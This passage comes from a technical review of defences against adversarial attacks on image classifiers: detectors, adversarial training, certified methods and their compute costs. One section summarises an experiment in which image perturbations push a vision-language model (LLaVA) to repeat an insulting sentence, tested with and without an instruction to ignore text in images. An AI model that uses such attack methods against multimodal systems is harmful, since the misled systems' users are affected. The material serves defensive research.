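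The classifier is impractical because it has to search through every input within the budget. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) describe one exact method for this kind of search in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off, and the method has to consider both states of every unit that a change within the budget might switch. With N such units there are up to 2ᴺ cases, so a hundred units could mean about 10³⁰ cases.

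The construction needs no extra training data, however. It uses the finished detector as it stands and adds work only when an input arrives.

### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 1 − β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector with a robust accuracy with detection of at least 1 − β at distance ε. The detector runs the classifier on the input, then searches within ε/2 for any input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input.

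For example, a classifier on the number line might answer A below 5 and B above it. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 7.8, the classifier answers B. The detector searches from 3.9 to 11.7, finds inputs below 5 labelled A, and rejects the attacked input. This works because the midpoint between the clean and attacked inputs is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so a wrong label on the attacked input must differ from the midpoint's label.

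Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof needs the midpoint to exist. It exists for the maximum-change and Euclidean distances, but may not when distance is a count, such as the number of flipped copies in the five-copy code. Majority voting still recovers the message after two flips, so it resists every change of up to half of five flips, since flips are whole numbers. The theorem would then imply that some detector catches five flips, but five flips turn 00000 into 11111, which is also a valid message.

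The classifier built from a detector keeps or improves on the detector's clean accuracy, but the detector built from a classifier rejects every clean input too near a class boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the original classifier's robust accuracy. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, found a similar trade-off in two-class problems, where increasing robustness worsens performance on clean inputs however the designer chooses which ones to reject. Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, studied a statistical test for deciding which of two distributions produced a set of samples, some of which an attacker may have replaced. Their rule answers when the samples look typical of one distribution and otherwise abstains. Widening what counts as typical reduces needless abstentions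 but makes it easier for an attacker's altered samples to pass as typical.

The equivalence lets researchers apply known limits on classifiers to detectors. For some artificial tasks, for example, high clean accuracy provably rules out high robust accuracy at distance ε, and the same limit then applies to detectors at 2ε. (The paper says ε/2, which looks like a slip because the theorem does not support it.) Proofs that a robust classifier is hard to compute do not extend to detectors, because the classifier in the theorem is also hard to compute.

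### What fourteen detectors implied

Tramèr used the first construction to check 14 published detectors, comparing each one's claimed result at distance ε with the best known classifier at ε/2. Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so most of the figures come from a bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error).

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. An input counts as a failure only if the system misclassifies the clean version, rejects the clean version or misses the attack, so the failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the three rates. The sum may count some inputs twice, in which case the implied claim is stronger than the bound. Papers that gave only an area under the ROC curve could not be included, because no such bound follows from that area.

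On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 4.0, a detector that Raghuram and others published in 2021 had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images. By the proof, such a detector could be turned into a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% (100% minus the three rates) at half the budget. The best existing classifier at that budget, 2.0, scored 10%.

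Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. The table lists three of the twelve, including a detector by Miller and others (2019) and the feature squeezing of Xu and colleagues. The last two rows are the exceptions, a detector by Jha and others (2019) and a test by Roth and others (2019) that checks whether noise changes the class scores.

| Detector | Images and budget | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
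|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and others | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and others | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and others | ImageNet, maximum change 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

If the Miller result held against the strongest possible attack, it would imply that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.45. The best classifier achieved 30% at that distance, and none of the 14 papers mentioned a breakthrough in classification. Weak testing is the likelier explanation, since most of the papers had tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

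Raghuram and others did use adaptive attacks, but their MNIST test allowed a Euclidean budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. A competent attacker could therefore turn one digit into another, so their reported 74% cannot be a worst case.

The comparison is somewhat harsh on the detectors in two ways. It treats a detector's result against a few fixed attacks as a claim about every attack, which some inventors may not have intended. Also, the classifiers were probably trained for the usual budgets, such as a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A classifier trained for 1.45 would likely have beaten 30%, though it is hard to believe that it would have reached 75%.

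A detector that passes the check may still be useless. The noise test passed by a wide margin, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already built attacks that it never detected.

### Certified defences

Certified results avoid the problem of weak attacks. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and others published in 2021.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
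|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures match the theorems closely, and the detector runs efficiently. But rejection gained only four points over the classifier, which had a certified accuracy of 33% at the same budget of 8/255 without rejecting anything.

Tramèr concedes that the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Unlimited computing power clearly helps certification, since a defender could prove robustness by checking every input within the budget. It would therefore not be very surprising if a certified detector outperformed the best certified classifier.

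Later work improved certified detectors. Sheikholeslami and others had given the network an additional class, "abstain". Their method certifies an image if, for every change within the budget, each wrong class scores below either the true class or the abstain class. Baharlouei and colleagues added several abstain classes because one might not capture all the attacked images. At first the network sent every attack to only a few of them, so they added a penalty that spreads the attacks out. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 5% over a single abstain class. If a gain of that size held at 8/255, the detector would pass the classifier's 39%.

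### Whether unlimited computing would help

The case against the 12 detectors depends on the assumption that a classifier with unlimited computing time could not easily beat today's best. If one could, it would be unremarkable for a detector to imply that such a classifier exists.

Tramèr thinks defenders lack data rather than computing power. Other researchers have proved that, for an artificial task with two overlapping clusters of points, greater robustness requires more training examples, however much computing power the defender has. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. The classifier in the theorem also gets unlimited computing power only at test time, which is presumably less useful than having it during training.

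Much of the progress since then came from synthetic images, which complicates this argument because developers in effect used computation to make up for missing data. The narrower claim about test time still holds, because they used that computation during training.

Experiments on test-time computing have mostly supported Tramèr. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that clean up each input or adjust the network before answering. None was significantly better than an ordinary robust network, and four weakened their underlying network. The best of the nine had a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, but in the re-test it scored 66.6%, the same as its underlying network alone. However, these defences used at most a few hundred times the usual computing, far less than an exhaustive search would need,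 so the experiments don't show what such a search would achieve.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related theoretical problem in which the attacker and defender both have limited computing power, and the attacker can submit any input, with no perturbation budget. It shows that detecting attacks and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification, but not for generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers.

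The expanded version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), explains the difference between classification and generative tasks. Suppose a defender gets good answers by doing extra work on each input. In classification, another defender can publish a fixed classifier, do the same extra work as a check, and flag the input if the two labels disagree. Only one label can be right, so a disagreement reveals an error. In a generative task, the two answers may both be valid even when they differ, so this check doesn't work.

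Gluch and colleagues use an artificial generative task. Each question gives a point reached in a long calculation that has no shortcuts, and a valid answer to a question at step ℓ must carry the calculation at least √ℓ steps further. The attacker puts a question to the fixed model, feeds the answer back as the next question, and repeats. If training covered a million steps, the model can no longer answer after about 2,000 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the question the model failed on, so that no detector can tell it from an ordinary one. A defender who works after seeing the question needs only about 1,000 more steps, and can do them on the encrypted version. The proof rests on several cryptographic assumptions, and Gluch and colleagues show that this gap between detecting attacks and resisting them does not exist for classification.

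### What a doubled budget leaves to gain

"Nearly as hard" allows for a factor of two in the budget, which can make a large difference to robust accuracy. The table compares the robust accuracy of Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, described earlier, at each budget and at half that budget. If these attack-based estimates are accurate, the second construction would turn the same network into an intractable detector whose robust accuracy at the full budget equals the network's at half the budget.

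| Budget | Without rejection | With an ideal detector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.7% | 81.1% | 3.4 |
| 4/255 | 68.9% | 77.7% | 8.8 |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 68.9% | 19.8 |
| 16/255 | 12.0% | 49.1% | 37.1 |

So at the usual budget of 8/255, rejection could add about 20 points of robust accuracy without implying that a better classifier than this one exists. Clean accuracy, however, would fall from 84.6% to 68.9%.

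It is uncertain how much of that gain a practical detector can achieve. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) rejected inputs close to the decision boundary of a small adversarially trained network. They report that rejection raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 44.8% to 63.4%. But in a separate comparison of attacks, they list only 45.8% for what they describe as the same defence under the same kind of attack, which would be a gain of one percentage point. They do not explain the difference.

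### Threats that the proof does not cover

The triangle inequality fails for adversarial patches, which replace one small area of a picture with anything the attacker likes. One small patch can change the top left corner and another the bottom right, but no single small patch can cover both corners. The classifier's search, starting from a patched picture, could therefore reach pictures that the attacker could never have made from the original, and the detector's robustness guarantee doesn't apply to those. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar proof could work for patches.

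The theorems also treat a detector as a function of one input, so they do not apply to USAD, which evaluates a batch of inputs together, or to Blacklight, which looks for similar queries.

They also do not rule out a detector whose weak points exist but are too hard for a real attacker to find. Gluch and colleagues mention work from 2020 that used digital signatures to construct tasks in which attackers with realistic computing power fail, although an unlimited attacker would always succeed. Nobody has shown anything comparable for photographs, and the record of broken detectors suggests that their weak points have not been hard to find.

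### Settings in which abstaining provably helps

In some settings, rejecting inputs gives protection that no improvement in the classifier could match. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer assigns every part of the feature space, however remote, to some class. At least one class covers no more than half of the space. An attacker who starts from an example of that class and moves far enough in a random direction lands in another class's region almost half the time.

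A simple rule that can abstain does much better. It gives the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". The rule abstains over most of the space, so a random line is unlikely to pass through one of the small regions where it gives a label. Leaving out constants, the attack's chance of success is at most m(τ/r)ⁿ⁻¹, where m is the number of training examples, r is the distance to the nearest example of another class and n is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 examples, 20 dimensions and τ a tenth of r, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁵.

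This does not contradict Tramèr, whose proof halves the attacker's distance limit, because this attacker has no such limit. A classifier that searched for the original input would need to know which direction the attacker had used. The defence also depends on that direction being random. Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose both the direction and the distance would always win.

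*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes all limits on the attacker and allows any test input. To compensate, the defender may abstain and may also look at the whole set of unlabelled test inputs before answering, which researchers call transduction. The defender needs to be able to abstain because it would otherwise have to label inputs unlike anything in training. It also needs to see the test set to stop an attacker who finds one misclassified input and submits it over and over.

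Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier as usual. When the test inputs arrive, it looks for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the test inputs on which the two disagree, then repeats the search. The share of test inputs it misclassifies plus the share of ordinary inputs it rejects is at most about √(V/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of training examples is n, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. With V = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 1%.

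The guarantee has not carried over to deep networks. Palumbo and colleagues attacked a version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 14.5% at its best setting, where it rejected no inputs.

They proposed their own combination of transduction and rejection, which uses Tramèr's second construction. If some classifier could resist changes of up to 2ε, transduction alone gives a guarantee for attacks of size ε, and adding rejection extends it to 3ε. However, the algorithm may not find a classifier that meets its conditions, in which case there is no guarantee.

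A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier cited in the paper. This is below the 79% that the best classifier scored at half the budget, so the result is at least plausible by Tramèr's check, although the theorems do not strictly cover transduction. The best ordinary classifier has since reached 75.28% without rejecting any inputs or having advance access to the test set.

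Abstaining can help even when inputs arrive one at a time. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a setting in which an attacker slips inputs into a stream of ordinary ones, and the learner sees the true label after each answer. Every wrong answer counts as an error, but abstaining counts only if the input was ordinary. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, the paper gives a method whose errors over T rounds grow no faster than about T^(2/3), or roughly 460 in 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier work had shown that if the learner cannot abstain, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples can prevent it from reliably learning even these simple classifiers.

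## What each defence costs to train and run

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but the developer only does it once. A detector usually takes little compute to train but adds work to every input the system serves. Which defence uses less compute overall depends on how much traffic the system gets and how large a network must be to resist attacks.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary training step consists of one forward pass and one backward pass through the network for each image. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because it computes two gradients of the loss at each layer. The gradient with respect to the layer's weights is used to update those weights, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs is used to compute the gradients in the previous layer. One training step therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

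Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that adversarial training with ten attack steps per training step takes about nine times the compute of ordinary training. The multiple would be eleven if an attack step took as much compute as a training step. Both need a forward and a backward pass, but an attack changes the image and not the weights, so its backward pass can skip the weight gradients. An attack step therefore takes the compute of two forward passes instead of three. The researchers trained with the TRADES loss, which adds some compute because it uses the clean image as well as the attacked one.

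| Part of one adversarial training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, forward and back | 20 |
| Output on the clean image, which the attack pushes away from | 1 |
| Clean and attacked images, forward, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradients for both images, back to the weights | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

An ordinary training step takes three passes, so the ratio is nine. The clean image goes through the network twice, and a program could save one pass by reusing the first result. The plain min-max objective, which trains only on the attacked image, needs 20 + 3 = 23 passes, just under eight times as many as an ordinary step. With the seven attack steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it needs 17, just under six times as many.

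### How far more computing would go

The cost per step is only part of the bill, because adversarial training also benefits from larger networks and many more images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much. They trained image classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10. The images came from seven generator settings that varied widely in quality, and each network saw each image about once. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that is essentially

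L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images, and better images gave a lower E.

According to the fit, the best network size and the best number of images both grow roughly with the square root of the computing budget, so a developer with four times the budget should about double each. By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its training run. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, beat its robust accuracy by about a percentage point. The largest run used 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust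 accuracy. Amini and colleagues later added their filter to this network.

That run took over 10²¹ operations (single additions or multiplications). Bartoldson and colleagues equate 10³⁰ operations with about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs, the processors on which developers train networks. At that rate, 10²¹ operations would take one GPU about four weeks, and longer in practice because training rarely runs at full theoretical speed. A company can afford this, but the run produced only a classifier for tiny pictures in ten classes, and it used about a fortieth of the operations that the same paper's rule of thumb gives for training Llama 7B, a small language model from 2023.

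Even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the human level, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their record run. This estimate is a very long extrapolation, more than nine powers of ten beyond the largest run used to fit the formula. By their own method of counting operations, those runs ranged from about 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.5 × 10²⁰.

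### Attacked images that people also get wrong

To find out why accuracy should level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled them. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy. If they labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted plateau.

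The budget of 8/255 is meant to be too small to change what a picture shows, but apparently it sometimes does so in images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers counted an attacked image as invalid unless at least two of the four people labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

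Three colleagues are a very small sample, so the agreement between 90.5% and the plateau may be partly luck. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, which suggests that the attack accounts for only about six of the missing ten points. However, AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often.

### Later evidence on the forecasts

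Nobody seems to have tested the forecasts with a much larger run. The gains since the 73.71% model have come from additions to finished networks, such as Amini and colleagues' filter. Bartoldson and colleagues argued that progress would need better methods more than larger runs, and so far that looks right. But the gains have been only a point or two, which leaves accuracy far below the plateau.

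Zimmerli and colleagues found similarly slow returns in 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the average attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. These were mostly ordinary models facing black-box attacks with no limit on the size of the change, so the results can't confirm a plateau for adversarial training at 8/255. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected image sets did better than others trained on far larger ones, which is consistent with the CIFAR-10 study's finding that image quality matters.

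### Cheaper adversarial training

Taking fewer attack steps reduces the compute needed for adversarial training. With one step, the attack takes as much compute as two forward passes and the update as much as three, so training takes five thirds as much compute as ordinary training instead of nine times as much.

"Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and others introduced in 2019, avoids the need for two passes. The backward pass of an ordinary update already computes almost everything needed for the gradient with respect to the image, so the method uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to change the image. It repeats this several times on the same batch, which lets the attack build up, and goes through the training set correspondingly fewer times, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. However, the network sees fewer different batches for the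 same number of updates.

In 2020, Wong and others returned to single-step training and reported that they had trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the free method. Much of this hundredfold difference came from general speed-ups rather than fewer passes. These speed-ups, such as less precise arithmetic and a faster training schedule, would shorten multi-step training too.

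Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes an abrupt collapse in which, within a few epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy under PGD drops to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts this with the gradual loss of robustness that can occur when adversarial training goes on too long. In its experiments, the collapsed network had almost entirely stopped using features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network behave differently whenever it appears. Here the trigger would be the pattern left by the single-step attack. The two explanations are compatible, but neither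 gives developers a simple rule for predicting when the collapse will happen.

One remedy, used by Wong and others, is to start each attack from a random point. *SORA* lists later methods that use more noise, adjust the step size for each image, or start from perturbations saved earlier in training. With any method, it is worth running PGD on some held-out images after every epoch and keeping the last weights that passed. A ten-step attack on 1,000 images takes about 21,000 forward passes, and a single-step epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 250,000, so the check adds about 8% to the computation for each epoch.

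### Spending computation at test time

A defence can also leave training unchanged and use more computation on each input. Zaremba and others (2025) found that language models that reason before answering resist many text attacks better the longer they reason. The effect was much weaker for altered images. The success rate of an attack on one model fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested.

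McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation works by helping a model follow its instructions, and that a model can only do this if its training lets it still make sense of the attacked input. They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had some and one had extensive training. Each version had to describe a photograph that contained an insulting sentence, while PGD altered the picture by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the sentence. In half of the tests, the prompt also included an instruction to ignore any text in the picture.

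The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model is less likely to write what the attacker wants.

| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already robust. This result comes from only two runs, but a test on a separate reasoning model gave a similar result. Longer reasoning made that model little more robust until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. Croce and colleagues had already re-tested test-time defences for image classifiers and found little benefit.

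So test-time computation looks like a supplement to adversarial training, not a replacement that needs less compute. It also takes a lot of compute to run. In one of McDonald and colleagues' examples, the model generated 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning about a single picture, and each token takes another pass through the language model.

### Fitting a detector

Most detectors don't change the classifier's weights, so they can be quick to train. Sotgiu and colleagues trained their support vector machines on only the features of 10,000 clean images, without generating any attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (2020) describes a detector that compares the classifier's outputs on an image and on edited copies of it. Preparing the copies took 0.5% of the time needed to prepare attacked images for adversarial training.

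This advantage disappears if the detector has to withstand adaptive attacks. Suppose the detector is as large as the classifier, like the verifier that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained on attacks against both networks. Each attack step runs forward and backward through both networks, which takes as much compute as four forward passes. Ten steps take 40, and updating the detector takes three more, for a total of 43, compared with 27 for adversarially training the classifier itself. Informed attackers have defeated most of the detectors that need little compute.

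Changing the classifier usually means fitting the detector again. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector made of small networks that reconstruct the values in a classifier's middle layers from those in its last layer. A large reconstruction error at just a few layers suggests an attack. A new classifier needs new reconstruction networks, and even a change in the type of image can require a new threshold. In tests on clean images altered in five ways, some severe changes caused many false alarms. Resetting the threshold on similar images brought the false positive rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%, close to the 5% target.

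A detector that works without the classifier avoids much of this refitting. *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022) presents one and reports that it also needs 10 to 100 times fewer operations than earlier detectors.

### Extra work and memory per input

The simplest checks run the classifier again. *Feature-Filter* (2021) removes some of the detail from an image and compares the two predictions, so it needs one extra forward pass and a little filtering. Feature squeezing needs one pass for each simplified copy of the image. The test that switches off parts of the network at random, which was the hardest for Carlini and Wagner to defeat, needs about 30 passes.

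Other detectors reuse values that the classifier has already computed. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports that its detector added 28.5% to a prediction time of 0.47 milliseconds. The detector also runs other models in parallel with the classifier. These add little delay but still use computing power, so the detector adds more than 28.5% to the total computation.

In a vehicle, delay can matter more than total computation. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) timed three detectors at 0.018, 0.023 and 0.049 seconds per image and judged them fast enough for self-driving cars. A camera running at 55 frames a second produces a frame every 0.018 seconds, so by these figures only the fastest detector could check every frame without more or better hardware.

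Detectors that compare an input with stored examples also need memory. In *FADER*, Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) counted 25,555 stored examples in Sotgiu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector, which may have to compare the input with every one. They replaced these examples with 900 reference points chosen during training. Resistance to attack stayed about the same, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 89.2%. Yun and colleagues calculate that storing 40,000 examples of 1,024 values each takes about 24 times as much memory as the weights of the small classifier they used. Also storing which examples are neighbours can raise this to almost 950 times.

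Blacklight, which looks for similar queries, stores very little data about each one. Li and colleagues report 2 gigabytes per million queries, so a service that receives ten million queries a day would add 20 gigabytes a day until it cleared the stored data. Hashing a query takes almost no time, and most of the processing time is spent searching for matches.

### Light and heavy detectors compared

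Yun and colleagues compared their detector with three others on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 1.7 million weights. The detector by Abusnaina and colleagues builds a graph of neighbouring examples. BEYOND, from *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), uses a second pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. The third detector is by Mao and colleagues.

| Detector | Operations per input | Weights | Size relative to the classifier |
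|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour graph | 0.29 billion | 8.3 million | 4.8 times |
| Yun and colleagues | 0.49 billion | 2.6 million | 1.5 times |
| BEYOND | 0.72 billion | 20.6 million | 11.9 times |
| Mao and others | 5.25 billion | 38.1 million | 22.0 times |

The number of operations doesn't reliably predict speed. The neighbour graph needs the fewest operations, but it is slow because it has to search a reference set. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* timed it at 9.2 seconds in a test that BEYOND completed in 1.1. A detector that needs little compute doesn't necessarily protect well either. When an attacker targeted Yun and colleagues' detector directly at 8/255, it withstood only 21% to 23% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

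A detector's speed also depends on how it is built. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) traces which units in a network contributed most to its answer and rejects the input if they differ from the usual ones for that class. On one network, the heavy version adds at most about 30% more arithmetic, but it must keep every intermediate result and sort many of them, which current processors do slowly. In ordinary software, its overhead was 15.4 times the prediction time on that network and 50.7 times on a larger one. A lighter version that examines less of the network added as little as 2% on specially designed hardware.

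Published rankings of detectors by speed can contradict each other. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, rates a detector based on distances between neighbouring examples as slow to train but very quick to run. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) found the same method to be the second slowest of seven on CIFAR-10, at 50 minutes per round of testing. The fastest took about half a minute, and the slowest, which checks many noisy copies of each image, took 143 minutes.

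### A worked budget

Suppose a developer is choosing between training a network adversarially and training it normally, then adding a detector. This comparison covers only the computation each option needs, not the consequences of wrongly rejecting inputs or any difference in protection.

Let D be the number of images shown during training, counting repeats. Ordinary training costs 3D forward passes and adversarial training costs 27D, so adversarial training costs an extra 24D, once. If the detector costs c forward passes per input and is cheap to fit, it becomes the more expensive defence after

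n = 24D / c

served inputs. Showing a network CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 200 times makes D 10 million. A check that costs one extra pass then overtakes adversarial training after 240 million inputs. A service with ten million inputs a day would get there in 24 days. For a run as long as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest, with D at 500 million, the figure is 12 billion inputs, or more than three years.

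The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. Single-step training costs only 2D extra, so detectors overtake it twelve times sooner.

| Extra cost per input | D = 10 million, ten attack steps | D = 10 million, one attack step | D = 500 million, ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 passes (light detector) | 842 million | 70 million | 42 billion |
| 1 pass (one filtered copy) | 240 million | 20 million | 12 billion |
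| 30 passes (parts switched off at random) | 8 million | 670,000 | 400 million |
| 50.7 passes (*Ptolemy* in software) | 4.7 million | 390,000 | 237 million |

The figures in the first and last rows are rough because they use measured time as a stand-in for computation. The count of inputs restarts whenever the developer retrains the network. A service that retrains every month and receives ten million inputs a day serves 300 million inputs per version, just enough for the one-pass check to use more computation than the shorter ten-step run.

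These figures assume that both networks use the same compute per input, but robust networks are often larger. If the robust network uses one and a half times as much, its training compute rises from 27D to 40.5D, and the detector's extra compute per input falls from one pass to half a pass. The break-even point for the one-pass check then rises from 240 million inputs to 750 million. If the robust network uses twice as much compute per input, the check never becomes the option that uses more compute overall.

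Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer can halve the size of a robust network and keep the same robustness with only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for a service that handles many inputs. Even at half the size, though, a robust network can need far more computation per input than a detector. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* lists 38.8 billion operations per input for leading adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of its time, more than 50 times as many as its own detector needs.

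## Why the two defences might cover each other's failures

The worked budget treats adversarial training and detection as alternatives, but a developer can use both by training the network adversarially and running a detector beside it. Yun and colleagues, for example, recommend their detector as an extra layer of security for adversarially trained classifiers. The argument for using both rests on four claims:

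- Adversarial training fails mainly on attacks that are larger than those used in training, or of a different kind.
- Such attacks leave traces that a detector can recognise.
- The attacks that a detector misses are mostly ones that the network classifies correctly anyway.
- An attacker cannot easily make one image that beats both defences.

Adversarial training only partly protects a network against small, familiar attacks. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained at a budget of 8/255, classified half of the images correctly when attacked at that budget and 12.0% at 16/255. A useful detector would therefore have to catch small, familiar attacks as well as large or unusual ones.

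Miller and colleagues give a reason to add a detector even if none of these claims holds. A robust classifier can answer correctly without anyone learning that an attack is under way, whereas an alarm lets the operator block the attacker's access or makes a self-driving car pull over. If the attacker supplied the image, a correct answer may be of no use to anyone else. When the detector raises no alarm, the robust classifier may still answer correctly.

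### Margins and enclosures

Biggio and Roli describe how each defence changes a classifier's decision boundaries. An ordinary classifier must assign a class even to regions of the feature space with hardly any training examples. This choice barely affects the training loss, so an attacker can often find misclassified inputs there. Rejection encloses each class and accepts only inputs near its training examples. Robust optimisation, which includes the min-max objective, widens the margin between classes.

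Suppose that the features of cat pictures lie at the point (0, 0) and those of dog pictures at (10, 0). Vertical boundaries at 2 and at 8 both separate them, but training against changes of up to 4 restricts the boundary to between 4 and 6. The classifier will still label the point (10, 50) "dog", although it is far from any dog picture. A detector that accepts only points within 3 of either class will reject that point, but it will accept an attacked cat picture that lands at (9, 0).

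Adversarial training widens the margin for a specific distance measure. In a linear classifier, training against maximum-change attacks keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, while training against Euclidean attacks keeps the sum of the squared weights small, so the two can produce different boundaries. An attacker who switches to another distance may find a narrower margin, and a detector could help against that attack.

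Biggio and Roli say that retraining on attacked inputs also tends to enclose the classes more tightly, so adversarial training may already provide some of what a detector would add. Rejection fails when an attacked image's features match those of another class, and their remedy is to retrain the deeper layers that produce the features, not just the last layer. Adversarial training retrains these deeper layers, which is probably the best theoretical reason to combine it with rejection.

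### The robot-vision experiment

This analysis grew out of an experiment on the iCub, a humanoid robot that a human teaches to recognise objects. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) attacked the robot's vision system, which crops each object from the camera image and passes it through a network trained on ImageNet. A separate classifier then identifies the object from 4,096 values in the network's second-to-last layer. The robot has too little computing power to retrain the whole network, so it updates only this classifier.

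Melis and colleagues modified the final classifier to reject images whose features are far from every object's training examples, using the kind of score that Sotgiu and colleagues later adopted. They compared it with two classifiers that could not reject images, on a set of 28 objects and an easier set of seven. The attack followed the gradient through the classifier and the network to search for the most confident wrong answer within a Euclidean limit on the change to each image.

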